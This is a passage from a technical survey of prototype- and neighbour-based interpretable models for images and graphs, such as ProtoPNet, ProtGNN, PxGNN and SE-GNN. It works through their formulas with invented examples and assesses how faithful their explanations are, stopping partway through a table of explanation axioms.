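KMEx had no unused prototypes on any dataset. Gautam and colleagues expected this, since k-means is unlikely to create an empty cluster with so few prototypes and so many images. They argue that unused prototypes give users a false idea of what a model needs for its predictions. This criticism is weaker for ProtoPNet than the percentages suggest. KMEx predicts from the nearest prototype alone, but ProtoPNet's final layer adds up the similarities to many prototypes, so a prototype that is never the closest can still affect a score.

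To measure divergence, Gautam and colleagues used a method that traces a prediction back through the network and assigns each pixel a share of the relevance. If e(i) is pixel i's share in the new model and e₀(i) its share in the original network, the divergence is

$$D=\sum_i e(i)\log\frac{e(i)}{e_0(i)}$$

The divergence is zero only when the two maps are identical. If the original network assigned half of the relevance to each side of an image and the new model put three quarters of it on one side, the divergence would be 0.13, the figure for digits. If the new model put everything on one side, the divergence would be 0.69, slightly less than the figure for faces. KMEx's maps are much closer to the original network's than ProtoPNet's are, as one would expect because KMEx shares the original network's encoder, but on faces they still differ considerably. The divergence compares only maps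 of pixels, so it does not measure whether the prototypes themselves are faithful.

KMEx displays each prototype as the training image closest to it. This image only approximates the prototype, which is the average of a cluster and usually matches no real image. As a result, the displayed image closest to an input can belong to a different class from the one the model predicts. In an invented example with one-number embeddings, class A has training images at 0, 1 and 5, so its prototype is at 2 and is displayed as the image at 1. Class B has images at 5.5, 6 and 6.5, so its prototype is at 6 and is displayed as the image at 6. The model assigns a new image at 3.8 to A, because A's prototype is 1.8 away and B's is 2.2 away. But A's displayed image is 2.8 away, which is farther than B's at 2.2. SIC avoids this problem by replacing each cluster centre with the closest real embedding from its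 class, much as ProtoPNet does in projection.

### Prototypes for graphs

ProtoPNet divides an image into a grid of only 49 patches, so it can check them all. A graph has no such grid, and the number of possible subgraphs grows too fast with the graph's size for a model to check every one. Graph models deal with this in several ways.

**ProtGNN** (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) compares the embedding of a whole graph with prototype vectors. It uses the same similarity formula and final layer as ProtoPNet, with five prototypes per class.

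Zhang and colleagues make a prototype visible by projecting it onto a subgraph of a training graph. They find the subgraph with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that tries promising sequences of steps without testing them all. The search starts from a whole training graph and removes outer nodes one by one, keeping the rest connected, until about five remain. After each removal, the encoder computes an embedding of the remaining subgraph, and the similarity between this embedding and the prototype guides the search. After 20 rounds, the best subgraph becomes the new prototype.

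The search may miss the subgraph closest to the prototype. As with ProtoPNet, the displayed subgraph still matches the prototype, because the model replaces the prototype with the embedding of whichever subgraph it found. But Zhang and colleagues project the prototypes only every 50 rounds of training and keep adjusting them in between. If training stops between two projections, the prototypes will have moved away from the displayed subgraphs, a consequence that Zhang and colleagues do not discuss.

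ProtGNN does not show which part of the new graph resembles a prototype. A second version, ProtGNN+, adds a small network that gives every edge of the new graph a weight between 0 and 1 for each prototype. Training adjusts this network to make the weighted subgraph as similar to the prototype as possible, with a penalty if the weights add up to more than ten. ProtGNN+ calculates its similarities from these subgraphs, so they affect the prediction. However, a drawing that shows each edge as either present or absent simplifies the calculation, in which an edge can have a weight such as 0.4.

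On a dataset of molecules, some of which cause genetic mutations, the prototypes for the harmful class included carbon rings and a group of one nitrogen and two oxygen atoms, both of which chemists already associate with mutations. On another set of molecules, training took 506 seconds for ProtGNN and 633 for ProtGNN+, compared with 178 for an ordinary GNN. *Interpretable Prototype-based Graph Information Bottleneck* criticises earlier graph prototypes for containing too much information from the entire graph, which can include irrelevant parts and omit important ones.

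**PIGNN.** *Prototype-Based Interpretable Graph Neural Networks* (Ragno, La Rosa and Capobianco, 2024) presents a model, which later work calls PIGNN, that compares prototypes with single nodes instead. Each prototype is a vector of the same kind as a node's embedding. To classify a whole graph, the model compares each prototype with every node and keeps its highest similarity, as ProtoPNet does with image patches. To classify a single node, it uses that node's own similarities. One version measures similarity by distance and another by the inner product, which multiplies two vectors number by number and adds up the results.

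The display shows the node most similar to the prototype and all nodes within k edges of it, where k is the number of message-passing rounds. Ragno and colleagues used three rounds. The subgraph therefore includes every node whose features could have influenced the embedding, which ProtoPNet's boxes are not guaranteed to do for pixels. But the subgraph may also include many nodes that had little influence. The molecules in the mutation dataset have 18 atoms on average, so the nodes within three edges of a central atom can make up much of the molecule.

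Prototypes of this kind can show what a model has learned before anyone examines individual predictions. Ragno and colleagues trained PIGNN on an artificial dataset in which each graph contains either a "house" of five nodes or a ring of five nodes. The prototypes for the house class all matched the house, but those for the ring class matched a loop of only three nodes. More than 86% of the graphs in the ring class had a similarity above 0.95 to these prototypes, probably because of a flaw in the program that generated the data. The model had apparently relied on the three-node loop as an easier clue than the ring.

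Dai and Wang, who had earlier designed SE-GNN, returned to the idea of a decoder in PxGNN. The model appeared in a 2022 preprint and then in a journal as *Towards Prototype-Based Self-Explainable Graph Neural Network* (2024). Each prototype is a complete graph pattern that the model generates.

For each class, the method uses k-means to cluster the embeddings of the graphs that the encoder assigns to that class, and selects the real graph nearest to each centre as a starting point. A prototype consists of one learned vector for each node of this graph. The decoder turns these vectors into node features and estimates the strength of the link between each pair of nodes, from 0 to 1. Without thresholds, nearly every pair would be linked, so Dai and Wang keep a link from the starting graph only if its strength exceeds 0.2, and add a new one only if its strength exceeds 0.8. Training adjusts the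 vectors but penalises large departures from the starting graph.

The encoder then embeds the generated graphs and the new graph in the same way. The M most similar prototypes vote, with weights

$$a_i=\frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{M}e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

where s_i is the similarity of prototype i and τ is a constant, which Dai and Wang set to 1. Between two and six prototypes represent each class, and M is equal to that number. In an invented case with M = 3, the nearest prototype represents harmful molecules and has a similarity of −1.0. The other two represent harmless ones and have similarities of −1.2 and −1.3. The weights are 0.39, 0.32 and 0.29, so the model predicts "harmless" with a probability of 0.61. The suggested explanation shows the most similar prototype of the predicted class, here the second-nearest, and so hides the nearest one's opposite label.

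The generated graph needs no projection, because the encoder compares that graph itself with the new case. But it may not exist in the training data. A real neighbour's label records a fact about the world, such as the result of a laboratory test. A generated molecule has not been tested, so its label is only the class that the model uses it to represent. It can help explain the prediction, but it is weaker evidence than a real neighbour that the prediction is right.

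In Dai and Wang's experiments, PxGNN correctly classified 82.0% of papers in a citation network, compared with 80.8% for an ordinary GNN, 80.3% for SE-GNN and 75.2% for ProtGNN. On the mutation dataset, its accuracy was 87.1%, compared with 84.6% for ProtGNN. Dai and Wang also compared its prototypes with known patterns in artificial data. On one such dataset, the average distance was 0.105 for PxGNN and 0.364 for the better of two post-hoc methods. This measures whether the model found the right patterns, but not whether it used them as the explanation suggests.

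### Exact and approximate steps

Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023) suggest in *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* that explanations from prototype models are faithful by construction as long as they refer to the prototypes themselves. Faithfulness is no longer guaranteed once someone translates a prototype into nodes and edges, because that translation is usually inexact. The same is true of image models such as ProtoPNet, whose score can be reproduced exactly from a complete list of similarities and weights but not from the boxes on the photographs.

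| Model | Exact | Approximate |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | Score from similarities; each prototype is the embedding of a training patch | Region of the photograph that represents a patch |
| KMEx | Class of the nearest prototype | Training image that represents a prototype |
| ProtGNN | Score from similarities; match between prototype and subgraph just after projection | Search for the nearest subgraph; match after further training |
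| ProtGNN+ | Score from similarities to weighted subgraphs | Drawing of weighted edges as present or absent |
| PIGNN | Score from similarities; choice of the most similar node | Which of the surrounding nodes mattered |
| PxGNN | Weighted vote; comparison with the generated graph | Drawing of links without their strengths; display of the predicted class only |

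## A graph model that predicts from the nearest labelled nodes

SE-GNN, Dai and Wang's 2021 model, classifies a node by comparing it with labelled nodes in the same graph rather than with prototypes. One of its test datasets is Cora, a network of 2,708 machine-learning papers in seven subject areas. Each paper is a node, each citation is an edge, and a node's features record which of 1,433 words the paper uses. Some papers have a subject label, and the model predicts the subjects of the rest.

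For each new node, SE-GNN scores its similarity to every labelled node, keeps the K highest-scoring ones and predicts the new node's label by a vote of their labels. The score has two parts, one for the nodes themselves and one for the edges around them.

### Node similarity

The encoder starts with a small network of two layers that processes each node's features and ignores the edges. One round of message passing then mixes in information from connected nodes:

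$$H^m=\text{MLP}(X),\qquad H=\sigma(\tilde{A}H^mW)+H^m$$

Each row of X contains one node's features, and MLP is the small network. Ã is a matrix of the connections between nodes, in which each node is also connected to itself and nodes with many edges get less weight. W is a matrix of learned weights, and σ is a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The final term adds each node's own embedding back in. The result, H, contains a 64-number embedding for each node.

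Dai and Wang use only one round of message passing because many rounds tend to make all embeddings alike, so very different nodes get similar scores. They also want to compare the surrounding structure separately, and more rounds would blend it into each node's embedding.

The node similarity between a new node t and a labelled node l is

$$s^n(t,l)=\text{sim}(h_t,h_l)$$

where h_t and h_l are their embeddings. Dai and Wang leave the choice of the function sim open. It could be cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two embeddings and runs from −1 to 1, or a measure that falls with distance.

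### Edge matching

The second part of the score compares the neighbourhoods of the two nodes. A neighbourhood here consists of all nodes within two edges of the central node, together with the edges among them. The embedding of an edge is the average of the embeddings of the nodes at its ends:

$$e_{ij}=\tfrac{1}{2}(h_i+h_j)$$

For each edge around the new node, SE-GNN finds the most similar edge around the labelled node. The structure score is the average similarity of these best matches, where M is the number of edges around the new node:

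$$s^e(t,l)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\max_{j}\ \text{sim}(e_t^i,e_l^j)$$

In an invented example, the new node has three edges in its neighbourhood and the labelled node has two.

| Edge near the new node | Similarity to labelled node's edge 1 | Similarity to labelled node's edge 2 | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| b | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| c | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The structure score is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.4) / 3 = 0.7. The overall similarity is a weighted sum of the two parts:

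$$s(t,l)=\lambda\,s^n(t,l)+(1-\lambda)\,s^e(t,l)$$

Dai and Wang set λ to 0.5 for every dataset. If the node similarity is 0.9, the overall similarity is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.8.

### The vote

The K labelled nodes with the highest overall similarity vote by the same formula as PxGNN's prototypes. Each node's weight is proportional to e^(s/τ), where s is its overall similarity and τ is a constant, the temperature, and the weights add up to 1. The model predicts the class with the most total weight. The table shows a made-up example with K = 3, at the temperature of 1 that Dai and Wang use and at a lower one.

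| Labelled node | Class | Similarity | Weight at τ = 1 | Weight at τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest | A | 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| Second | B | 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Third | B | 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| **Prediction** | | | B (0.63) | A (0.67) |

At a temperature of 1, the model predicts B even though the nearest node belongs to A. In this example, it predicts A only if the temperature is below about 0.21.

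### Training

The main training loss rewards the model when nodes with the same label are similar. For each labelled node t, the procedure draws a random sample of more than K other nodes with t's label and keeps the K most similar, which form the set P. It also draws 20 labelled nodes from other classes, which form the set Q. The loss, averaged over all labelled nodes, is

$$\mathcal{L}_c=-\log\frac{\sum_{i\in P}e^{s(t,i)/\tau}}{\sum_{i\in P\cup Q}e^{s(t,i)/\tau}}$$

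The fraction is the share of the vote that t's own class would receive if P and Q were the voters. If the three nodes in the table were the sample and B were the correct class, the share would be 0.63 and the loss 0.46. If A were correct, the share would be 0.37 and the loss 1.00.

Dai and Wang sample nodes instead of running the real vote because searching all labelled nodes at every step would be slow, and because a vote among the nearest nodes would contain too few dissimilar ones for the model to learn from.

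This loss involves only labelled nodes, which may be a small part of the graph. Dai and Wang therefore add two contrastive losses, which need no labels. They make two altered copies of the graph by hiding some of the features, at a rate of 20%, and replacing 10% of the edges with random ones. The first loss rewards the encoder for giving a node similar embeddings in both copies, and different embeddings from other nodes:

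$$\mathcal{L}_n=-\log\frac{e^{\text{sim}(h_i,\tilde{h}_+)/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{\text{sim}(h_i,\tilde{h}_j)/\tau}}$$

Here h_i is the node's embedding in one copy and h̃₊ is its embedding in the other. The sum covers h̃₊ and the embeddings of 100 other nodes. The second contrastive loss, L_e, has the same form but compares edges, and its purpose is to improve edge matching. The total is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_c+\alpha\mathcal{L}_n+\beta\mathcal{L}_e$$

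Dai and Wang tried values from 0.0001 to 1 for α and β. On Pubmed, a citation network of medical papers, values between 0.001 and 0.01 generally worked well.

### How much of the vote a display shows

SE-GNN's formulas and settings imply several limits on its explanations. The calculations from here to the discussion of computing requirements are derivations, not results that Dai and Wang report.

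Dai and Wang chose K from 25, 40 and 50. If all K nodes had equal weight, the three nearest would hold 12% of the vote at K = 25 and 6% at K = 50. Nearer nodes get more weight, but at a temperature of 1 the difference is small. With cosine similarity, one node can have at most e² ≈ 7.4 times the weight of another. If the similarities range from 0.5 to 1, the limit is 1.65 times, and the three nearest nodes hold at most 18% of the vote at K = 25. SE-GNN's rule is then close to a plain majority vote. A distance-based similarity with a wider range could concentrate the weight on fewer nodes.

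If only some of the K nearest labelled nodes are shown, they prove the prediction only when the leading class is ahead by more than the total weight of the nodes not shown. With equal weights and K = 25, at least 13 of the nodes shown must belong to the same class.

The number of labelled nodes also matters. Dai and Wang write that they use the standard split of Cora and Pubmed. Yang, Cohen and Salakhutdinov introduced the usual split in *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning with Graph Embeddings* (2016), drawing 20 labelled nodes per class and 1,000 test nodes at random. *Semi-Supervised Learning on Graphs Based on Local Label Distributions* (2018) describes the same numbers, with 500 more nodes for validation. On this split, Cora has 140 labelled nodes, and at most 20 can vote for any one class.

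| K | Share of the three nearest, equal weights | Largest share of the three nearest, similarities from 0.5 to 1 | Fewest voters from outside any one class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 12% | 18% | 5 |
| 40 | 7.5% | 12% | 20 |
| 50 | 6% | 10% | 30 |

With 20 labelled nodes per class, at least five of 25 voters belong to another class, even if the model ranks every labelled node of the right class first. Dai and Wang give a sample explanation in which a node belongs to class X because most of its K nearest labelled nodes do. This explanation cannot be true when K is 40 or 50, because 20 nodes are not a majority. Pubmed has three classes and so 60 labelled nodes, which means a vote among 50 includes at least ten from each class, whichever node is being classified.

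SE-GNN may not have used this split in exactly this way. The training procedure calls for more than K other nodes with the same label, but each node would have only 19. Training would have to draw some nodes repeatedly or use a smaller K, and Dai and Wang mention neither. The limit also disappears when many nodes are labelled. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) tested SE-GNN with 60% of Cora's nodes as training data in *SES*, a paper about a rival model. That is about 232 labelled nodes per class on average, enough for all 50 of the nearest labelled nodes to have the same label.

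Huang and colleagues also criticise the selection of nearest nodes as unstable. The prediction should be fairly stable, because replacing the last of the 25 voters changes only about 4% of the vote. But a slight change in similarities can replace all three displayed nodes without changing the prediction.

### Reading the similarity score

SE-GNN explains more about similarity than a wrapper box does, because its score divides exactly among the node and its edges. In the example above, the overall similarity of 0.8 consists of 0.45 from the nodes, 0.15 from edge a, 0.13 from edge b and 0.07 from edge c. A display could show these amounts for every voter, next to the matched edges. It could not show what makes two edges similar, which depends on the encoder.

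The drawing of matched edges also leaves out part of the input. It shows nodes up to two edges away, but the embeddings of the outermost nodes contain information from their neighbours, so the score depends on features up to three edges away.

Dai and Wang suggest a further explanation, which marks the most important edges around the new node. An edge's importance is its average similarity to its best matches around the K voters:

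$$p(e_t^i)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\text{sim}(e_t^i,e_p^{ij})$$

where e_p^{ij} is the best match for edge i around voter j. This measures how common an edge is among the voters, which can differ from its effect on the prediction. Suppose that an edge has a perfect match around every labelled node in the graph. It gets the highest possible importance, but it adds the same amount to every similarity. Equal additions cancel in the vote formula and do not change the ranking, so the match does not favour any class. A better measure of an edge's effect would compare its matches around voters of the predicted class with its matches around the others.

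### Limits of edge matching

The model looks for a match for every edge around the new node, but edges around the labelled node can go unmatched without lowering the structure score. Suppose a new paper has two edges in its neighbourhood and a labelled survey article has 300. If two of the survey's edges are identical to the new paper's, the score is a perfect 1, regardless of the other 298. If the survey were the new node and each of those 298 edges had a best match of only 0.2, the score would be about 0.21.

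If the embeddings stay fixed, adding edges around a labelled node can only raise its structure score, because each new edge is another candidate for the best match. Labelled nodes with large neighbourhoods therefore have an advantage. The node similarity limits this effect, since it is half of the total score and a survey's embedding may differ from a narrow paper's. Averaging the scores in both directions would count the unmatched edges without requiring more edge comparisons, because the model already compares every edge around one node with every edge around the other.

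Several edges can also share one match. In the table of edge similarities, edges a and b both match the labelled node's edge 1. A new node with 50 nearly identical edges could match a labelled node that has just one such edge, so the structure score does not measure how often a pattern occurs.

SE-GNN's edge matching also doesn't measure how the edges fit together. Suppose that all nodes have the same features, and that a new node is in a ring of three nodes while a labelled node is in a ring of six. Every node has two connections, so the encoder gives them all the same embedding. All the edges then match perfectly, and SE-GNN treats the two nodes as identical. Different features would usually prevent such an extreme result. For an artificial graph without features, Dai and Wang used each node's number of connections and number of triangles as features, which would distinguish the two rings.

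Averaging the embeddings of an edge's two nodes also loses information. An edge between a paper on genetics and a paper on neural networks can get the same embedding as an edge between two papers that each combine both subjects. The model can therefore display two edges as a perfect match even though they look quite different to a reader.

### Classifying first and finding neighbours afterwards

SE-GNN's encoder could learn to recognise a new node's class first and then place the node near every labelled node of that class. This would reverse the order that a neighbour explanation suggests, in which the model finds similar nodes and then infers the class from them. The main loss allows this because it falls whenever selected nodes with the same label become more similar, and it does not reward preserving differences among them.

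Training can keep pulling nodes of the same class together even after the training nodes are classified correctly, because the loss stays above zero. With cosine similarity, K = 25 and a temperature of 1, the loss cannot fall below 0.10, even if all nodes of the same class have a similarity of 1 and all others a similarity of −1.

*Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) proves that, when a related loss is minimized, all examples with the same label have exactly the same embedding. Lee, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning*, call this "class collapse" and study a mixture of two losses. One pulls examples with the same label together, while the other treats every example as distinct, as SE-GNN's contrastive losses do. Each class shrinks to a single point if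 only the first loss is used, and all examples end up equally far apart if only the second is used. When both are used, the result depends on how they are weighted.

These theorems do not cover SE-GNN, because its main loss has a different form and its similarity score includes matched edges. Lee and colleagues also assume embeddings with at least about as many dimensions as there are training examples, although their experiments suggest that the results hold more widely. SE-GNN's embeddings have 64 dimensions, and the usual Cora split has 140 labelled nodes. SE-GNN's contrastive losses work against collapse, but it is unclear how much they help. The loss weights that did well on Pubmed, 0.001 to 0.01, are small, but they are not directly comparable with the balance that Lee and colleagues analyse.

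If collapse were complete, the explanation would add almost nothing to the predicted class. All 20 labelled papers on neural networks would have the same embedding, so a new paper would have the same node similarity to each of them. If the unlabelled papers had collapsed as well, an edge in Cora could have only 28 embeddings, one for each pair of classes, including pairs of the same class. Edge matching would then compare which subjects occur around two papers. The vote would still determine the answer, but "this paper resembles these 20" would mean little more than "the encoder placed this paper among those on neural networks". The same problem arose in Su and colleagues' experiments when "similar" statements were those with nearly the same toxicity score.

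Dai and Wang's results give some evidence against complete collapse. They built an artificial version of Cora with three distinct patterns per class and many noisy copies of each, and SE-GNN was good at retrieving copies of the right pattern. A fully collapsed model could not have distinguished the three patterns. But the dataset was designed to have clear subgroups, which a real class may lack. A direct test would measure how much the similarities vary among labelled nodes of the same class, and whether that variation corresponds to differences a person would recognise.

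### Computing cost

SE-GNN has to compare every edge around a new node with every edge around every labelled node. Dai and Wang give the cost of one prediction as approximately

$$O\Bigl(d\cdot|E_t|\cdot\sum_{l}|E_l|\Bigr)$$

where d is the length of an embedding, |E_t| is the number of edges around the new node and |E_l| the number around labelled node l. If every neighbourhood has 50 edges and there are 140 labelled nodes, one prediction takes 50 × 50 × 140 = 350,000 comparisons of edges. With embeddings of 64 numbers, that is about 22 million multiplications. The last layer of an ordinary GNN would need 448 to turn one such embedding into scores for seven classes. Doubling the size of all neighbourhoods would quadruple SE-GNN's cost, and doubling the number of labelled nodes would double it.

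Huang and colleagues measured how long several methods took to explain the predictions for every node in Cora. SE-GNN took 1 minute 32 seconds and SES took 4.3 seconds. SES trains a component that marks important features and edges, so it doesn't need to compare pairs of nodes. Both times include training, but the SES time excludes another 6.5 seconds of training that improves its accuracy and not its explanations. GNNExplainer, a post-hoc method that searches for the important part of a graph separately for each node, took 9 minutes 50 seconds. These times don't show how long a trained SE-GNN takes to make one new prediction, but the formula suggests that large, densely connected graphs would make it slow.

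### Predicting links

Dai and Wang proposed extending the idea to link prediction, the task of deciding whether two nodes should be connected. *Self-Explainable Graph Neural Networks for Link Prediction* (Zhu, Luo and colleagues, 2023), which Wang co-wrote, introduces a model for this task called ILP-GNN. The paper gives the example of a social network user who likes football, art and music. Whether this user will befriend a music lover depends mostly on the user's friends who also like music, so the model selects different friends for each possible link.

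To judge a link between nodes i and j, ILP-GNN looks at the nodes connected to i and selects up to K that are most similar to j. It then does the same in reverse. The explanation therefore consists of connected nodes, whereas SE-GNN's nearest labelled nodes can be anywhere in the graph. The similarity score gives a weight of 0.3 to closeness in the graph and 0.7 to similarity of embeddings. Nodes connected to both i and j have priority. The model adds a weighted average of the selected nodes' embeddings, n_i, to the node's own embedding, r_i, and calculates the probability of a link from the result:

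$$h_i=r_i+\gamma n_i,\qquad p_{ij}=\text{sigmoid}(h_i\cdot h_j)$$

The constant γ controls the influence of the selected nodes, and the sigmoid function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

Zhu and colleagues tried values of K from 1 to 6 and generally got good results between 2 and 4, so a display can show every selected node. But the selected nodes do not fully determine the prediction. Multiplying out the formula (a derivation) gives

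$$h_i\cdot h_j=r_i\cdot r_j+\gamma(n_i\cdot r_j+r_i\cdot n_j)+\gamma^2\,n_i\cdot n_j$$

The first term does not involve the selected nodes directly. Each r also contains information from all of a node's connections, including those the model did not select.

An extra loss encourages the model to select useful nodes. For each real link, it compares the probability the model predicts using the selected nodes with the probability it predicts using other connected nodes, chosen at random, and applies a penalty unless the first is at least 0.5 higher. The model can avoid the penalty by selecting better nodes or by giving a lower probability with the random ones. This affects how to interpret a test in which Zhu and colleagues removed the most important nodes and ILP-GNN's performance fell more than that of two other models. The drop shows that ILP-GNN relies on those nodes, but training had directly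 rewarded a gap of this kind.

*Self-Explainable Graph Transformer for Link Sign Prediction* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a later model that predicts whether a link is positive or negative, such as trust or distrust. The model compares the distance between two nodes with the median distance from one of them to its 40 nearest positive connections and the median distance to its 40 farthest negative ones. If the medians are 1.2 and 3.0 and the two nodes are 1.8 apart, the model predicts a positive link because 1.8 is closer to 1.2. The nearest few connections are again little help in understanding the rule, since a median of 40 distances depends on the two in the middle. Some of the negative connections may not be real records either. In one dataset, more than 80% of nodes have no negative connections, so the model infers some from the rest of the graph.

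## What can be proved about neighbour explanations

If a model takes a vote among 25 examples but displays only one, the same example could appear next to different predictions. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) defines two measures of how often this happens, consistency and sufficiency.

### Consistency and sufficiency

Their framework applies to any classifier f that comes with an explainer e. In one of their illustrations, a classifier labels a photograph "savannah" and gives the explanation "contains a zebra". Consistency requires that all photographs with this explanation get the same label. Sufficiency requires that every photograph containing a zebra gets that label, even if its own explanation mentions a baobab tree instead. Both are probabilities:

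$$m^c(x)=\Pr\bigl(f(x')=f(x)\mid e(x')=e(x)\bigr)$$

$$m^s(x)=\Pr\bigl(f(x')=f(x)\mid e(x)\text{ applies to }x'\bigr)$$

Here x' is a random input of the kind the model will receive in use. Averaging over all inputs x gives the score for the whole model.

It is easy to see whether "contains a zebra" applies to a photograph, but less clear when a training example applies to a new input. Dasgupta and colleagues offer two definitions for explanations that show a single neighbour. Under the first, an example applies to an input if it is the nearest stored example. Sufficiency then equals consistency, because an example applies to exactly those inputs that receive it as their explanation. However, a person who sees only one stored example cannot check whether another is nearer. Under the second, an example applies to every input within a fixed distance τ of it. This is easier to check, but several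 examples can apply to the same input.

In an invented data set, each case is a single number. The training set has one example at 2 and 23 at −7, all labelled A, and one at 7 and 23 at 12, all labelled B. The new inputs are the whole numbers from 0 to 9. One model predicts the label of the nearest example, and another takes an unweighted vote among the nearest 25. Both display only the nearest example.

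| Inputs | Example displayed | One-neighbour prediction | Votes among 25 | 25-neighbour prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 2 (label A) | A | 24 for A, 1 for B | A |
| 3, 4 | 2 (label A) | A | 1 for A, 24 for B | B |
| 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 7 (label B) | B | 1 for A, 24 for B | B |

If the ten inputs are equally likely, the scores are as follows.

| Measure | One neighbour | 25 neighbours |
|---|---|---|
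| Consistency | 1 | 0.76 |
| Sufficiency, nearest example | 1 | 0.76 |
| Sufficiency, within a distance of 3.5 | 0.83 | 0.75 |

The one-neighbour model has perfect consistency by construction, because its prediction is the label of the displayed example. The 25-neighbour model displays the example at 2 for five inputs. It assigns three of them to A and two to B, so consistency is 3/5 for the first three and 2/5 for the other two. Consistency is 1 for the remaining five inputs, and the average is 0.76. The score is low because the display leaves out 24 of the 25 voters, not because the votes are close, since every vote is 24 to 1.

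Even the one-neighbour model is no longer perfectly sufficient under the distance definition. The example at 2 is within 3.5 of the input 5, but the model assigns that input to B because the example at 7 is nearer. Each of the two examples applies to six inputs, and the model gives one of those six the other label.

The scores also depend on which inputs the model is given. If all inputs were between 5 and 9, the 25-neighbour model would have a consistency of 1. Dasgupta and colleagues found a similar effect when they divided census records into two groups with different shares of high earners. The method with the highest consistency in one group did not have the highest in the other.

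High consistency does not prove that the examples played any part in the prediction. Suppose a lender shows one borrower next to every prediction of repayment and another next to every prediction of default. Anyone could infer the prediction from the borrower shown, so consistency would be 1, although the two borrowers reveal nothing about the model's rule. Measuring sufficiency would usually expose the problem, because the borrower shown for "repay" is likely to be close to some applicants who the model predicts will default.

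### Limits of measurement

To estimate either measure from a sample of n inputs, Dasgupta and colleagues compare each input with the others to which its explanation applies:

$$\hat M=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1(N_i>1)\,\frac{N_i^{\text{same}}-1}{N_i-1}$$

N_i is the number of sampled inputs to which explanation i applies, and N_i^same is the number of those with the same prediction as input i. Subtracting 1 excludes the input itself. If the ten inputs above were a sample, the estimated consistency of the 25-neighbour model would be 0.70.

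An explanation that applies to no other sampled input adds zero to the estimate, however faithful it is. In one experiment, an explainer highlighted every word of each film review. Its true scores were 1, because the whole text determines the prediction, but the estimates were 0 because no two reviews were the same. The problem also affects k-NN models that display all their neighbours. Their consistency is 1 by definition, but Dasgupta and colleagues needed more samples to confirm it as k or the training set grew. With 140 labelled nodes, as in the usual split of Cora, there are 447,580 possible sets of three, so a test of 1,000 nodes would repeat few of them.

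Dasgupta and colleagues prove that this problem is sometimes impossible to solve. They construct two explainers that give identical explanations on any finite sample, although one has scores of 1 and the other has scores of 0.5. For long lists of neighbours, evidence of faithfulness therefore has to come mainly from how the model works.

### Guarantees for prototype models

Soria and colleagues apply a stricter standard to ProtoPNet, an image model that adds up weighted similarities to prototypes. They call an explanation sufficient only if every input that fits it gets the same prediction. ProtoPNet displays the prototypes most similar to the input, which implies that the rest are no more similar than the least similar one shown.

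| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Similarity, image 1 | Similarity, image 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back and white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal's beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal's yellow crest | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |
| **Score for emperor** | | | 47 | 137 |
| **Score for royal** | | | 115 | 115 |

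If the display shows only the top prototype, both images get the explanation "royal's beak, similarity 8", even though the model classifies the first as a royal penguin and the second as an emperor.

A calculation from the same formulas shows that displaying the top two prototypes is enough to guarantee the prediction for image 1. The second is the emperor's neck patch, with a similarity of 3, so no undisplayed prototype can exceed 3. In the worst case for the royal penguin, the emperor's beak and the black back both have a similarity of 3 and the royal's crest has 0. The royal penguin still wins by 95 to 81. The neck patch is evidence for the losing class, but showing it limits how much contrary evidence the undisplayed prototypes could add.

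Soria and colleagues trained ProtoPNets on seven datasets and added prototypes to each explanation until it guaranteed the prediction. This took an average of 8.8 prototypes for handwritten digits, 24.9 for cars, 41.4 for the ten kinds of object in CIFAR-10 and 239.3 for birds. For cars, correct predictions needed an average of 12.3 and wrong ones 140.6. Because ProtoPNet usually displays about ten, Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all its original explanations are misleading. Their evidence doesn't fully support this conclusion, because their check covers every combination of similarities consistent with an explanation, including some that real photographs may never produce. The check shows that ten prototypes rarely guarantee a prediction, but it doesn't measure how often real images with the same explanation get different predictions.

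Geometry can narrow the limits, since a patch that is very close to one prototype cannot also be close to another prototype far from the first. With this method, explanations needed 8.7 similarities on average for CIFAR-10 but more than 10,000 for birds, each between one patch and one prototype.

Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond $L_2$*, extend the method to models that use cosine similarity. If a patch z has similarity s to prototype p, and p has similarity t to another prototype q, then

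$$st-\sqrt{(1-s^2)(1-t^2)}\ \le\ \text{sim}(z,q)\ \le\ st+\sqrt{(1-s^2)(1-t^2)}$$

With s = 0.8 and t = 0.6, the patch's similarity to q can be anything from 0 to 0.96. With s = 0.99 and t = 0.1, it must be between −0.04 and 0.24. These examples suggest that one displayed match tightly restricts the others only when it is nearly perfect.

### Why heatmaps fail

The guarantees above concern similarities to prototypes. ProtoPNet also uses heatmaps to show which part of a photograph produced each similarity. In *Keep the Faith*, Wolf and colleagues test both steps against six axioms from earlier work on explanations that give each pixel a share of the output. They call an explanation faithful if it satisfies all six, which is a narrower meaning than the word has elsewhere.

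| Axiom | Requirement | Violation in ProtoPNet |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | A pixel whose change alters the output has a share other than zero | Cutting the map down to its top 5% removes pixels that had an effect |
| Completeness | The shares add up to the difference in output between two inputs | The map covers all patches, but the score uses only the closest |
| Dummy | A pixel with no effect has a share of zero | The map can highlight irrelevant pixels |
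| Linearity | If a model is a weighted sum of others, so are its shares | A logarithm comes between distance and score |
| Implementation invariance | Models with identical outputs have identical shares | None reported |
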